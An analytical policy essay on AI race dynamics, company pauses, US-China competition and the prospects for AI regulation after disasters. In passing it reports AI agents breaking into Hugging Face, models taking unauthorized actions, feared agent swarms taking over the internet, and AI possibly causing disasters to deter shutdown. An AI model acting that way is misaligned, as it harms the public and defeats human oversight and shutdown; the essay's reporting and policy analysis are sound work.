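One week after Russell spoke to AFP, Anthropic dropped a commitment in its safety policy to halt development on its own if its models outpaced its safety procedures. In *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, Shapero (2026) reported the company's argument that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In June the company said that a worldwide slowdown would probably be good, but that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Anthropic Calls for Pause of Global AI Development*.

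The employees' letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), makes the same point about every company and country, saying each is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. It asks the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Eventually, 1,386 people at frontier companies signed it, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

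On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and that he feared a swarm of agents like the one that broke into Hugging Face could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly the access of an employee, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to letting in the evaluators whether or not any other company did. The other two proposals need partners, and Amodei noted that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

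Altman, Musk and Hassabis all publicly agreed the same day that a slower pace was needed, according to *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026, The New York Times). The whole sequence took nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

The four chief executives Russell names had now all said in public roughly what he said they believed in private. Their statements seem to support him strongly, but we can't tell from them which game the executives are playing. In both tables, each company prefers a joint pause to a joint race, by 3 to 1, so a chief executive in either game would happily endorse a slowdown for everyone. The games differ only when a company is sure its rivals have stopped and has to decide whether to take advantage, and no company has been in that position.

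The proposal also suits Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. If every company slows by the same amount, the leader stays ahead. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf added that Amodei was worried, but not enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. The sale is a fair test of how much he wanted to slow down, since a company has fewer investors to answer to before it goes public. Amodei might reply that Anthropic needs the money to stay ahead, and that being ahead gives it more influence over its rivals. That is a good reason to continue if the influence is real, but the same argument would justify continuing indefinitely.

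### What the companies did alone

By the time Amodei published his essay, two companies had paused some of their work. Kahn (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had disclosed a two-week training pause after the Hugging Face break-in. On 21 August its largest run of reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training, was still on hold. Altman told Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, that the company was studying "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI also said its expanded monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Anthropic paused some training after its own models took unauthorized actions, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. But "neither is stopping", Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

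These pauses are weak evidence of restraint because they followed accidents. A car company that recalls a model with faulty brakes stays in the car market. Anthropic's next delay is a better test because no incident forced it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced on 30 November that the company had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, meaning its trained parameters, from theft.

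Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It moved more than 100 technical employees from improving model capabilities to alignment and related projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. As an experiment, it promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build better ones.

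So a frontier company can slow down alone. Nobody dismissed Amodei for it, and investors don't seem to have minded. When OpenAI paused in August, Heath found it hard not to imagine a strong market reaction if the company had been publicly traded. Anthropic had been publicly traded for less than two weeks when it announced its delay in November (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, to $98.85, above their $83 offering price (Parekh, 2026, *AI*, citing Reuters).

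One morning's share price is limited evidence. Investors may have welcomed the security work, the prospect of rules that Anthropic already followed, or something unrelated. They may also have judged the delay too short to matter. Ordinary shareholders could not have outvoted Amodei and his co-founders anyway. The episode counts against the idea that investors will punish any restraint, but we can infer little from it about how they would treat a company that stopped for two years.

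### Six weeks or three days

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wrote that the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days in a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts how AI development might accelerate. The group's forecasters suspect this estimate is slightly too low.

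Both figures can be right because they measure different things. Six weeks is the delay to one company's next training run, while the forecasters' figure is the delay to the arrival of dangerous capabilities. In the meantime, Anthropic's researchers can go on testing ideas at a smaller scale, improving existing models and using those models to help with research. A company can therefore give up a good part of its lead and delay dangerous capabilities by only a few days. This weakens the hope that conscientious companies will solve the problem one by one, and it is stronger support for Russell's demand for government action than for his claim that chief executives are powerless.

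The 14-day wait does more. Lifland estimates that if it remained in place throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which uses the same group's model, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers would keep using the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, starting at 60 days, but even that would gain only about four months, and in his September essay he had hoped for "an extra year or two". All these figures come from one model of a process nobody has yet seen, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the large gap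 they show between what a company gives up and what the world gains.

Häggström (2026) was scathing in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. In September he had compared the situation to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei offering to slow to 50. After reading the second essay, he changed the speed Amodei was offering from 50 to 85.

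### When stopping alone is a bad bet

A company may also keep going because it thinks the world is safer with it in the race, which is a more respectable reason than fear of its investors. RogerDearnaley illustrated this argument with numbers in a comment on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Suppose Anthropic thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds powerful AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if somebody else does. Then stopping alone is a bad choice, even for someone frightened by a 20% chance of disaster.

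The bet is worse than it looks from these numbers, because Anthropic may stay in the race and still lose. If it has a one in three chance of finishing first, staying raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60% to about 67%, a gain of less than seven percentage points. Anthropic has to weigh that gain against its effect on the other companies. If its presence makes them hurry, and hurrying lowers everyone's chance of a good outcome by seven points or more, the world would be better off if Anthropic left.

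Amodei's strategy is for Anthropic to lead the field and set an example that rivals copy, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He says that when a recruit picks Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026) likes this effect but objects, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that by racing towards superintelligence in order to lead on safety, Anthropic pushes others to race as well. Amodei grants that being ahead speeds up the field, and that Anthropic's example would still work to some extent if it were not in the lead.

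Every company can also tell itself that it is the most careful one. If each thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of turning out well and its rivals' only 60%, they will all stay in the race, and most of them will be wrong. This trap differs from the prisoner's dilemma because nobody in it has to be greedy. To get out of it, the companies would need evidence about whose methods are safer, and a company is badly placed to judge its own.

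### Checking that a rival has slowed

If the companies are in an assurance game, the value of Anthropic's delay depends on whether OpenAI and Google can tell that it is real. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and be using its computers for the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Someone replied that an employee would expose a fake pause. That may be true, but a competitor deciding whether to give up a lead worth billions would want more assurance than the possibility of a whistleblower.

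Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than one-off decisions to slow down. Amodei's evaluators could provide some of this. They would see training plans as well as finished models, and could report a company that broke its commitments. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf thinks the comparison fails because banks listen to supervisors who are backed by the state, and evaluators invited by a company would not have that backing.

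Karpf's objection is decisive if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where a company that is caught racing loses only its reputation. It is weaker if they are in an assurance game, because the others start racing again once they discover the cheating, and the cheat's payoff drops from 2 to 1. Nobody knows which game the companies are in, and it may differ between them, so it is sensible to have both evaluators and penalties. If the penalties turn out to be unnecessary, they do little harm.

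### If America stops

The same tables can describe two countries. Bartlett quoted Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, as saying that China will win the AI race and is only a nanosecond behind. Those who want faster development conclude that America has to hurry or China will get there first. Amodei accepts part of this argument. He calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable," partly because he says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

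This argument works only if Chinese developers keep going when American ones stop and are close enough to pass them. Getting there first must also bring a lasting advantage, which means the winner has to control what it has built. Russell thinks the argument goes wrong in assuming that control. He describes people running towards a cliff as fast as they can, looking at one another and asking why they aren't stopping. Which laboratory builds the machine matters a great deal if somebody can control it, but not otherwise, so much of the disagreement about China is about control. Amodei, who thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", has a reason to care who wins that Russell lacks.

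Russell also disputes the idea that China doesn't regulate AI, calling it "a completely false narrative". He said China's rules are strict even compared with Europe's and forbid systems that could escape human control. He added that China cares less about being first to AGI than about spreading AI through its economy as a set of tools. He treats weapons as a separate matter.

He is right that China regulates AI. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The United States has no equivalent federal requirement.

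However, the rules' strict requirements do not address what worries Russell. They forbid, among other things, content that calls for the overthrow of the socialist system, and they exempt AI that a company develops but does not offer to the public. They would also not apply to a Chinese company running a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A framework that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2025 does discuss the loss of human control, but it is guidance, not law. Russell makes these rules sound stronger than they are when he says that you "can't build" such systems in China.

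His account of China's aims fits the government better than the companies. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on adoption, calling for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and 90% by 2030. But Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said the company's goal is AGI. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and the ultimate aim was superintelligence. They could be boasting to attract recruits and investors, but so could American executives. Anyone who takes the Americans at their word about AGI should do the same for Chinese executives.

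### How long a lead America has

If America has a long lead over China, it can slow down without losing that lead, and the argument for hurrying is weak. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The true gap may be wider than Raschka's figure because the leading American companies have stronger models that they have not released, but it may be narrower if the Chinese companies are also holding models back.

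A six-week pause by all the American companies would use up about half the lead by Raschka's figure and less than a quarter by Epoch's. So Huang's "nanosecond" is wrong, and America could slow down for weeks or a few months without falling behind. But it could not stop for two years, let alone the 50 that Russell told Bartlett he would like, unless China slowed down as well.

This assumes that Chinese companies would progress as fast with nobody ahead of them, which depends on how they have been catching up. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it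 to build competing models, but it is common and not illegal in itself. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as standard practice. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that an American official said Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

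Washington's view of distillation undermines the case for hurrying. If Chinese companies are catching up mainly by learning from American models, they will slow down when those models stop improving, and America would lose little of its lead by pausing. If distillation is only one factor, Chinese companies could keep improving without American help, and a long pause would be riskier. People who say both that China is copying everything and that it would surge ahead the moment America stopped need to explain how that could happen. One possible explanation is theft, since a thief who stole the weights of an unreleased model would not have to wait for its release. This is partly why Anthropic is spending its six weeks on security.

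Lifland draws a different conclusion from the short lead. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and America cannot slow down for that long on its own, so it needs a deal with China. He wants America to pause its AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have America resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei would rather keep developing AI while restricting China's supply of advanced chips and seeking cooperation on safety. He welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that America has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

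Lifland's plan is to act like a player in an assurance game, offering to pause and racing only if the other side races. It depends on China believing the offer and fearing the same catastrophe. Russell pointed out that the American government openly says it wants to "dominate" in AI, which gives a Chinese official good reason to suspect that a proposed pause is a trick. Anthropic's call in June for a worldwide slowdown met similar suspicion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that, only days earlier, the company had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares at a valuation close to $1 trillion.

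## Whether governments will act before a disaster

Russell looks to governments to end the race, but he recounts a conversation that suggests they might not. The head of an AI company, whom he will not name, told him that the best anyone could hope for was a disaster on the scale of the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in the Soviet Union. The executive thought nothing smaller would make governments regulate AI.

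### One conversation, told four times

Russell told the story as early as 3 October 2025, in The AI in Business Podcast's *Human Compatible AI and AGI Risks*, where he described the conversation as recent. He repeated it on The Diary Of A CEO on 4 December, to The Times the same month, and at NDTV's conference in New Delhi in February 2026. He seems to have been describing the same conversation each time, so the retellings add no evidence for it, and he is the only source.

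Russell's accounts of the executive's prediction differ. He told Whitworth, who interviewed him for The Times, that the executive doubted regulation would come "unless there's a Chernobyl-scale disaster". In New Delhi he said that such a disaster "would get governments to regulate". The first version makes a disaster necessary for regulation, while the second makes it sufficient. NDTV reported the prediction as Russell's opinion, although in the quoted words he attributes it to the executive.

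Russell doesn't act as if he fully believed that only a catastrophe could make governments act. According to Bove, he told AFP that he had come to the New Delhi summit because it helps if governments understand the issue. On the podcast, he urged listeners to contact their representatives.

Even if Russell remembers the remark exactly, it is a political forecast from somebody with a stake in it. An executive who says that only governments can stop the race, and that they won't, gives himself a reason to continue. But he has probably talked to more ministers than most people who would disagree with him. Kennedy (2026) reports in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* that Geoffrey Hinton made a similar-sounding prediction in November 2026, but that doesn't corroborate what the executive told Russell.

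### How big a disaster

Russell described four such disasters to The Times: a coordinated attack on financial markets that causes a global recession, cyberattacks that bring down the world's communications, a war or civil conflict that starts because AI has influenced people's opinions, and a small engineered pandemic. He said any of them could kill thousands or millions of people, directly or through economic collapse, and cost from several hundred billion to trillions of dollars. People might use AI to cause such a disaster, or AI systems might cause one as a warning to anyone who tries to shut the systems down.

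Chernobyl itself was near the bottom of that range. It killed about 30 workers and firefighters within a few months, and a 2005 United Nations study estimated that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most exposed people.

Russell uses "Chernobyl-scale disaster" to mean an AI accident bad enough to force governments to regulate but short of extinction. Such a disaster would therefore lead to regulation by definition. A more useful question is whether an AI accident on the scale of Chernobyl would make governments regulate.

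The executive's remark contains three claims: that governments do not regulate AI now, that they will not start without a disaster, and that a disaster would lead them to make good rules. People tend to argue about the first claim and take the third for granted, although it can be tested against many past disasters.

### What past disasters did to the rules

In March 1979 a valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control panel made it look as if the valve had closed, so the operators cut back the emergency water. About half of the reactor's core melted, but nobody died. A presidential commission reported within seven months, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission held up new operating licences for most of a year while it tightened its requirements for training, control rooms and emergency plans. The power companies set up their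 own inspectorate because they realized that another accident at any plant could close all of them.

This is the best precedent for the executive's hope, and the accident was smaller than Chernobyl. But the United States already had a four-year-old nuclear regulator with engineers on its staff and the legal power to refuse a licence. The accident gave the regulator a reason to use that power. Creating the agency, hiring the engineers and writing the rules in the same few months would have been much harder.

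An earlier near miss had prompted less action. The same kind of valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio in 1977, and the operators made the same mistake, but the reactor was running at low power and survived. An engineer at the manufacturer urged his company to warn its other customers, but it still hadn't done so when the accident happened in Pennsylvania.

Chernobyl is a weaker precedent. Because of a design flaw, the reactor's emergency shutdown could briefly increase its power. Soviet specialists knew this from earlier incidents but had not properly warned the operators. In August 1986 a Soviet delegation told experts in Vienna that the operators were mainly to blame, and an international review did not shift the emphasis to the design until 1992. Engineers modified the other reactors of the same type, and Russia was still running several almost 40 years after the accident.

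Within five months of the Chernobyl explosion, governments had agreed two treaties, one on notifying neighbouring countries of an accident and one on helping afterwards. A treaty on the safety of the plants themselves took eight years. It has no penalties and relies on countries reviewing one another's reports. Italy went much further and closed its nuclear plants after a referendum in 1987. Whether that was a good rule depends on your view of nuclear power, but it had little to do with the flaw in the Soviet reactor design, which Italy didn't use.

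Covid-19 was worse than most of the disasters Russell described to The Times. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic led to almost 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. Governments still disagree about whether the virus spread from animals at a market or escaped from a laboratory, and they have not agreed on binding international rules for inspecting laboratories that work on dangerous viruses. Such rules would make sense even if this virus came from a market, but the dispute about its origin has made it easy for governments to avoid writing them.

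An AI disaster could easily leave the same kind of dispute. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered in about half an hour. Regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation. Five years after the crash, prosecutors charged a London trader whom that explanation had not mentioned. If AI systems helped to cause a global recession, banks, central banks and AI companies would all have reasons to blame one another, probably for years.

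After a disaster, legislatures also tend to pass whatever bill is already available. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent three years investigating drug prices, and his bill was stalling in 1962 when Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, most of them in Europe. Congress passed the bill within months. Its most important new rule, which Congress had prepared for other reasons, required manufacturers to prove that a drug worked. The rule has been a good one, but the problem with thalidomide was that it was dangerous.

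So a disaster is most likely to produce good rules when people can agree on its cause, an agency exists that can act on it, and somebody has already drafted sensible rules. Waiting for the disaster provides none of these. Governments that wait are also assuming that a survivable accident will come before an unsurvivable one. Russell compared building superintelligence to putting the whole world on an aeroplane that never lands and has "to work perfectly for ever", which leaves no chance to learn from a crash.

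### Lobbying and campaign money

Russell attributes governments' inaction mostly to money. On the podcast, he contrasted experts, who have no money to offer, with companies holding out "$50 billion checks". According to Taylor (2023), in *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree*, he had given a different reason in London in September 2023, saying that governments had been "lulled into inactivity" by decades of hearing that regulation stifles innovation. The two problems need different remedies, because evidence might change the mind of a minister who sincerely believes that rules are bad for growth but is less likely to sway one who wants a data centre in their region.

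Promises of investment are legal and usually public. Ordinary lobbying costs far less than the promised investments. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, almost seven times as much as in 2023, and Meta reported about $24 million. Small sums can still have an effect. In June 2023, TIME reported, based on documents obtained from the European Commission, that OpenAI had urged European officials not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk. Several changes OpenAI proposed later appeared in the text the European Parliament approved. Google and Microsoft had argued for similar changes, so OpenAI may not have been solely responsible.

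Russell thinks large gifts to Trump bought a promise not to regulate AI. Musk alone spent more than $250 million helping Trump and other Republicans in 2024, but no such promise is on record. Musk also doesn't fit the claim well, because that year he publicly supported a California AI bill that would have been stricter than anything the state has since passed.

The midterm elections of November 2026 gave the clearest view so far of AI money in politics. Most of it went through super PACs, American political committees that can raise unlimited sums but may not coordinate their spending with candidates. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counted $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs. Groups that want light regulation spent $27.9 million of this, and groups worried about safety or hostile to the industry spent $44.4 million.

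The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, the main network on the industry's side. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. These gifts total more than twice what the whole industry side spent by Gage's count, so a lot of the money may still be available for the next election. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation.

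Most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, including the South Carolina candidate who was the PACs' biggest bet of the general election (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). All 11 candidates targeted by two groups hostile to the industry also lost. Days before the vote, Sledge (2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*) reported that the super PACs were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties.

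These results are weaker evidence about the politics of AI than they seem. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, so a group that backed Republicans was going to lose many races whatever it stood for. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but it is easy to tell a pollster that something matters. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI had decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures.

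The local measures are better evidence because people voted directly on data centres. Voters sided against them in 40 of 41 measures. They were mostly worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution, not extinction. But the "$50 billion checks" pay for data centres, so these voters were still turning the money down. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) also found that opposition to data centres had helped shape several important races.

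Russell's description of experts with no money facing rich companies was therefore out of date by the end of 2026, at least in elections. It is still more accurate for Washington in years without an election, because companies can offer investment at any time.

### The law when Russell spoke

On 4 December 2025 the United States had no federal law on the safety of frontier models, and the White House and many Republicans in Congress were trying to stop the states from passing their own. The House had voted that spring for a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Amodei opposed it in The New York Times, as Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* recounts. In July the Senate removed the ban from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. A week after the podcast came out, Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold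 broadband funding from states that passed them. Whitworth wrote that Trump had "blocked" the states from regulating, which is an overstatement because a president can sue over a state law but can't repeal it.

California had passed one by then, SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death. They may not punish employees who warn about such risks. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, but it cannot order the company to hold back a model. Companies also have a lot of freedom over what they promise, as OpenAI showed.

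New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul didn't sign it until December, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report an incident.

The EU had gone furthest. Its AI Act became law in August 2024, and the rules for general-purpose models started to apply a year later. Companies that offer the most powerful models in the EU must test them, reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, protect the models' weights and report serious incidents. The accompanying code of practice lists loss of control among the risks to assess. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the rules and to restrict their models or have them withdrawn from the European market.

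The claim that governments do not regulate AI was thus true of the United States but not of the European Union. Russell came close to saying this when he told The Times that the United States was, to some extent, "the odd one out". But most of the companies he worries about are based there, and the EU's powers mainly cover models that companies put on sale in Europe. Those powers would be little help if an accident happened during testing in California.

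### What changed in 2026

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise in Congress that would have set national AI rules and overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, the first version of which would require the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks, report incidents and hire independent auditors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

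*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious federal proposals that existed by 4 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block a dangerous model, and none would override stricter state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the mildest, since it would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues regard this as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. No law requires the administration's current practice, so it can end whenever the president loses interest.

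The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three and the only one with sponsors from both parties, though only one sponsor is a Republican. It would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally, and would make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to other people. It would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's models improve, including by forbidding fully automated AI research. This is the only proposal that addresses the race. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the Act became law, which would be July 2028 if Trump signed it in January 2027.

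In Europe, governments moved the other way. An amendment that came into force in July postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. It also postponed duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year to August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay left the rules for general-purpose models in place, so it has limited bearing on Russell's argument.

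In November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree on a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

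| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Could officials use it to stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law, in force | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, in force from January 2027 | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Law, in force | Yes, within the EU |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law, main duties postponed | Not under the postponed duties |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Yes, if it passed |
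| MONITOR Act | Bill | Yes, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes, and they could limit the pace of development |
| Paris Call | Voluntary declaration | No |
| UN appeal | Appeal by the Secretary-General | No |

The election made an American law more likely but far from certain. The morning after, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. If Trump vetoed a bill, Congress would need two thirds of each house to override him, which would take 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives even if every Democrat voted in favour.

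The executive's forecast that governments won't act without a disaster already looks too pessimistic as a general rule. California, New York and the EU all legislated without one. Washington is the harder case, but incidents that killed nobody seem to have moved people there. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and dozens of other organizations sent Senate leaders a letter citing the summer's incidents and whistleblowers as reasons for binding federal standards. In six months, the leading proposals had gone from overriding state laws to leaving stricter ones alone.

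That looks more like the reaction to Three Mile Island than the reaction to Chernobyl, except that no American agency yet has the power to act on the lesson. A White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If they miss the deadline, the government's response will make it clearer how much it can do without Congress.

### Would the rules protect the public or the companies?

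One common objection is that regulation would protect the companies Russell criticizes from competition. In November 2025 the libertarian magazine Reason published a response to Amodei's television interview, arguing that the rules he wanted would benefit Anthropic and other rich companies, because they can afford to comply and newcomers can't. When Amodei set out a plan for legislation a year later, David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump, called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term means that an industry has gained control of the rules meant to restrain it. The Nobel-winning economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that this is the normal result of regulation, because a few companies that each have a lot to gain will lobby harder than millions of people who each have a little to lose.

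There are good reasons to worry that governments won't act before a disaster. For 40 years, the American board that licensed airlines didn't let a single new company onto the main long-distance routes. In October 2026 Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it even harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. He thought the company's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns.

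If, for example, testing and audits cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. Lawmakers can avoid this disparity by exempting small companies. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, for whom the same $20 million would be less than 4%. The FRONTIER Act's requirements also depend on a developer's size.

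But exemptions that protect competition can also make AI less safe. Russell fears powerful open-weight models as well as powerful companies, and a small developer may one day be able to build something dangerous cheaply. Anyone who wants both competition and safety will have to set the limit by what a model can do instead of how much its maker earns, and a small company with a dangerous model would then have to pay as a large one does.

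Industry leaders also don't all act as if strict rules would benefit them. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife gave $25 million to the network that opposes them, which you wouldn't expect if strict rules helped the biggest companies. Anthropic gave money to the side that supports the rules. At least one of the two companies must be wrong about its own interests, have motives besides profit, or expect something from the bill that the other doesn't.

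The concern about capture is about who writes the rules and who checks them. The organizations behind the ARI letter addressed this concern by asking that the government, "not AI companies", set the standards. Alex Krasodomski of Chatham House, a British think tank, similarly argued in *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) that people should take Amodei's September warning seriously but not let it become cover for entrenching American companies.

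Airliner certification, Russell's own model for AI regulation, can fail even where the rules are strict. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and the agency's officials did not fully understand the software that could push the plane's nose down. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts therefore deserve a close look, since both would rely on independent organizations to examine models. If the developers choose and pay those organizations, an examiner who is too strict may lose their business. The SAFE AI Act would avoid that problem by having the government do the testing, but the government would have to hire people whom the companies can pay much more.

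### The complaint that rules would come too early

Other critics say nobody knows enough about AI yet to regulate it well. David van Weel, then a NATO official, supported quick regulation at the London event in 2023 but warned that rules based on the AI of the day would be obsolete in two years and would probably hinder innovation. Alex Younger, a former head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, said laws are often out of date by the time they pass, and too many of them could leave Britain dependent on China. Taylor reported both comments.

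Van Weel was right about rules that describe a particular technology. A 2023 law that regulated chatbots by the length of their answers would be no use against a swarm of agents. SB 53 and the EU's rules have a similar weakness, since both identify the most powerful models by the amount of computing used to train them. If a developer finds a way to train an equally powerful model with less computing, that model could fall below the limit.

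Russell's proposal at the same event was less vulnerable because it concerned behaviour. He wanted governments to forbid acts such as an AI system copying itself or hacking into other people's computers, whatever technique the system used. A system that broke the rule would have to be taken off the market, and its developer would pay 10% of its annual revenue. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The rule would have been as clear then as it was in September 2023, and the fine for a company of OpenAI's size would have been more than $1 billion.

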